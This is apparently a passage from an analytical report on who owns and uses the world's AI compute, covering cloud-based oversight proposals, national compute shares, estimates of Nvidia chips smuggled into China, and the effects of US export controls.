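A table of users can go out of date quickly, as happened with the Colossus 1 site in Memphis. Until spring 2026, SpaceXAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the chips it used. In May 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is more than twice what it spent on all its cloud compute in 2025.

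SpaceXAI still owns Colossus 1, but its competitor Anthropic now decides what the chips there compute. Epoch AI's list of record-setting sites shows SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user, even in the entries for 2024 and early 2025, when SpaceXAI was still using the site itself. A reader could easily credit Anthropic with compute that it did not yet have.

Google, the largest owner of compute, has also become a customer of SpaceX. From October 2026 it is to rent 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times what buyers paid on long contracts in August 2025. Compute was evidently scarce enough in 2026 for an owner to charge competitors a very high price.

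### Could two developers end up with most of the compute?

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb most of the world's compute within about five years. Together they used 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. You starts from 20% and supposes that their compute keeps growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's had done, while the world's grows threefold:

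share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which You rounds to about 80%.

The result depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If the two developers grew 3.5-fold a year instead, they would have only 43% after five years. You calls the example naive and says two years of data are too few to establish a stable trend.

Figures from November 2026 suggest that the gap has not closed. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the capacity of newly sold chips was growing 2.5-fold. Spending is an imperfect guide to how much compute a company gets, because prices change. Chips usually give about 30% more compute per dollar each year, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

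Money could also run out, but this is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as its test case. Outside investors are willing to pay for a lot of hardware. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to enable more than 20 GW of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The two AI companies had about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025.

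Even if You is right, the fast growth must eventually end. Once the two developers use nearly all the compute there is, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, from a level that You expects to approach $1 trillion in 2026. You thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

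### Oversight through cloud companies

Concentrated ownership means a government has few companies to deal with. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The companies would secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and act against those that break the rules. They would not have to read customers' data or code, because they already have non-confidential information about each job that can show how much compute it has used and whether it is a large training run or inference.

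The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX together own nearly 80% of the world's compute, so rules for seven companies would reach most of it.

But cloud companies can check only on their customers, and much frontier AI work is done without an outside provider. DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI accounted for just over half of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, and they mainly used their parent companies' chips. A government could put the same reporting duty on the parent companies, which must already keep track of their own chips. But Google would then be reporting on itself, and officials would need inspectors or outside auditors to confirm its reports. Anthropic's purchase of TPUs will also put some of its compute beyond what cloud companies can check. By contrast, SpaceX could now report on Anthropic's use of Colossus 1, which had no outside customer before.

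Customers also split their work among several providers. In 2026 Anthropic was renting from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, and none of the four could see how much compute it rented in total. Some capacity passes through two companies before it reaches a user. Epoch AI points out that Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. To measure each customer's total, a government would have to combine the providers' reports and make each company in the chain name its customer.

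The unlisted owners are another gap. Their chips come to about 3.3 million H100e, nearly twice what OpenAI used, but many of these owners are probably small. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If this is true of their compute, those 15 average less than 60,000 H100e each, which is close to the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Officials could focus on the large owners first and use chipmakers' sales records to find the others. Nvidia already estimates who its final customers are, partly from purchase orders, even when it sells through a server manufacturer.

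The hardest objection to answer is that such rules would rely on the companies that already have the most power. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and also rent chips to competing developers. A duty to monitor customers would give them a reason to look more closely at competitors' work, and a power to enforce the rules could give them a pretext to cut competitors off. Limiting the checks to non-confidential information, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would reduce the risk of prying. A government could reduce the risk of unfair cutoffs by keeping that decision for itself. Cloud companies would still have power because compute is scarce, and they can refuse to renew a competitor's contract whether or not they have a duty to report.

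## Trade, court and production records: how compute is divided between countries

US companies own most of the world's AI compute, but many of their chips are abroad, and some chips reach Chinese buyers despite US export controls. To estimate each country's share, researchers therefore use customs statistics, court cases and estimates of Chinese production as well as company accounts. The United States is far ahead in all their estimates, but the estimates for China differ by a factor of three.

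| Estimate | United States | China | What decides the country | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI supercomputers | about 75% | about 15% | where the system stands | March 2025 |
| Chip owners | at least 78% | just over 5% | where the owner is based | end of 2025 |
| Chip imports | 72% | about 10% | where the chips end up | since 2022 |

The survey shares are from Pilz and colleagues, and the Chinese ownership share is from Epoch AI. The 78% is the combined share of the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX. The third row is from a database that Epoch released in October 2026. Epoch's 10% figure for China includes chips that China makes itself, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*.

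The US figures fit together fairly well, since US companies also own chips abroad.

The survey's 15% for China is probably too high. Pilz and colleagues found less than 4% of Google's TPUs, most of which would have added to the US total. China's share has also been falling, so an earlier estimate should be higher than a later one. However, the survey may have undercounted China's compute, because Chinese owners disclose little. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's figures for Chinese sites as lower bounds for this reason.

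The survey also gives inconsistent figures for the US lead over China. Pilz and colleagues write that the United States had almost nine times as much compute, but their totals of 850,000 and 110,000 H100e give a ratio of 7.7, and their percentages give a ratio of five.

Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, could explain most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate for smuggled compute of about 3% of the world total, which would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%. Customs records may capture some of these chips, because selling them is legal in China and importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese officials.

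### From customs records to chips

Customs offices record shipments under standard product codes. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. To estimate how many chips a country keeps, an analyst can add up the value of its imports under these codes, subtract re-exports, and divide by the price of a chip. Customs records omit chips that never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds domestic production.

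The codes are much broader than AI chips and, as Tom's Hardware points out, do not separate an AI server from a cheap laptop. The price per unit helps distinguish them. In *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculated average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers traded through Indonesia and Malaysia. Ordinary servers cost far less, while eight Blackwell chips alone cost about $260,000 to $340,000.

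Countries also record their trading partners differently. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. This helps explain why China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan to China as Taiwan does. Nanos and colleagues regard the gap as evidence of smuggling, but ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, can take the same route.

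False declarations are harder to correct for, because a falsely declared shipment that gets through is never recorded under the server codes. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

### How many chips smugglers have brought to China

Epoch AI estimated smuggled compute in two ways. The first looks at how chips leave legal supply chains. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, which come to 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this total:

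- US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. They explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, and other passages of the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e.

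Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, investigators and journalists probably miss most smuggling. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose half of the 282,000 H100e reached China. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000 H100e. If they detect 10%, it is 1.4 million, and if they detect 80%, it is 176,000. Epoch's full model gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its median detection rate of about 25% draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the rate for chip smuggling may well be different.

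The second method estimates smuggled compute from sales inside China. In 2024, newspapers found 70 to 100 sellers, whose deals ranged from dozens of chips to a few thousand. Epoch's researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales volume of each, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

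Epoch's headline estimate, which combines the two methods, is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is less certain than it looks, because Epoch averaged random draws from the two models, which narrowed the range and put its lower end above that of either method. Epoch says the true figure is almost certainly above 300,000, but its first method allows for considerably lower figures.

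Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first, for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended their work to 2025.

| Medians | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2024–25, ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
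| 2024–25, Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Over the two years combined, Epoch estimates 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more compute, because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The rough agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's second method uses several CNAS assumptions.

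Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the smuggling cases, roughly $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, at most about a quarter of Epoch's median. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because if an ordinary server from a Malaysian factory goes to China through Singapore, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia.

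Nanos and colleagues give a much higher total of more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips in China, which would be 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e, depending on how many are Blackwells. But their estimate is from December 2026, and it includes at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone, enough for about 600,000 H100e. Adding this to Epoch's median for the end of 2025 gives about 1.3 million, which is within that range, so the two estimates are compatible.

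Estimates of China's total compute differ more. Epoch's figures imply about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria counted the chips China has obtained by every route, while a colleague, Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute Chinese models need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million without seeing each other's results, although Corvino admits that the second estimate involved a lot of guessing. Epoch's total comes close to 2.8 million only at the top of its range for smuggling.

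### US chips that Chinese companies rent

None of the national shares show how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, the imports database counts them as Malaysian and the owners database assigns them to the cloud company.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 38,000 H100s.

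China could be renting at least as much compute from US cloud companies as it has obtained through smuggling. King (2026) argued in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of US cloud compute could be adding over 60% to China's own. Using Epoch's figures, a 60% increase would be about 0.7 million H100e if China's own compute excludes smuggled chips, or 1.1 million if it includes them. But King's figure is an estimate of what is possible, and cloud companies do not publish the data needed to confirm it.

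When King wrote in May 2026, such renting was generally legal. Since 19 November, much of it has required a US license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Officials decide case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

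The rule's threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s by the conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Tencent's deal in Japan is about 50 times as large. Because 760 H100s need only about 1.1 MW of IT power, satellite images are no help in enforcing the rule, and officials will depend on what data centers know and report about their customers.

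Chinese companies still have legal ways to rent chips. The rule exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media, and a provider may find it hard to tell whether a customer also uses the chips to train language models. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company may build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

### What China makes itself

Chinese production is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If the world adds about 30 million H100e this year and Nvidia makes 60% of that, Huawei's output would be below about 700,000 H100e. That could be roughly as much as smugglers bring into China.

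Huawei plans much better chips by 2030, but US export controls restrict the most important ways of increasing its output. Epoch thinks Huawei's production could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. That would not necessarily mean Huawei makes less than it does now, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has compute equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than two-thirds as much as a single building at Stargate Abilene. Tencent's deal in Japan alone provides almost half as much compute as Horinger.

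### Can a state deny others compute?

Prices suggest that export controls make compute scarcer in China. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they could easily get enough chips legally. Before the US restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth, which came to only 220,000 H100e. That is about $80,000 per H100e, over three times what an H100 cost elsewhere. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the H20's H100e rating understates its value for inference.

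It is less clear how much of the US lead is due to the controls. US companies also have more money to spend. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. But the controls could be partly responsible for that gap, since a company short of compute can serve fewer customers.

Enforcement has been slow. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only in late November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation. Smuggling may also be more common than the known cases suggest. After reviewing six months of government records, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

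Companies can still react quickly to the threat of enforcement. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, after the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

The US government is sometimes willing to let China buy chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 but more memory. A seller may export at most half as many H200s to China as it sells to customers in the United States. It is unclear how many H200s China has received since. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Nvidia was restarting production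 for Chinese customers in March. But in late April Epoch AI still considered the effect on legal shipments uncertain.

Denying chips to many countries at once has proved politically difficult. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have limited many countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, to about 50,000 H100s each over three years, less than half of what one building at Abilene contains. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration never enforced the rule.

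Opponents of export controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push China to build its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on US technology. China's response when the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 partly contradicts this argument. China restricted the imports, so its government evidently wants to replace US chips even when it can buy them.

Rhodium Group modelled the ratio of US compute to the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the lenient scenario, Chinese companies rent through US hyperscalers. In the strict scenario, the United States blocks smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licenses.

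| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict | 12× | 17× | 5× |

If Huang is right that strict controls lead to strong Chinese production and lenient ones to weak production, the US lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, but in 2027 it is much larger under strict controls. If Chinese production does not depend on US policy, strict controls give the United States a larger lead in both years. On these figures, the self-reliance argument casts doubt on whether controls would help the United States in the long run, but it does not imply that they would shrink the US lead by 2030. After 2030, a China with a strong chip industry of its own could catch up faster, and the United States would have little left to withhold from it.
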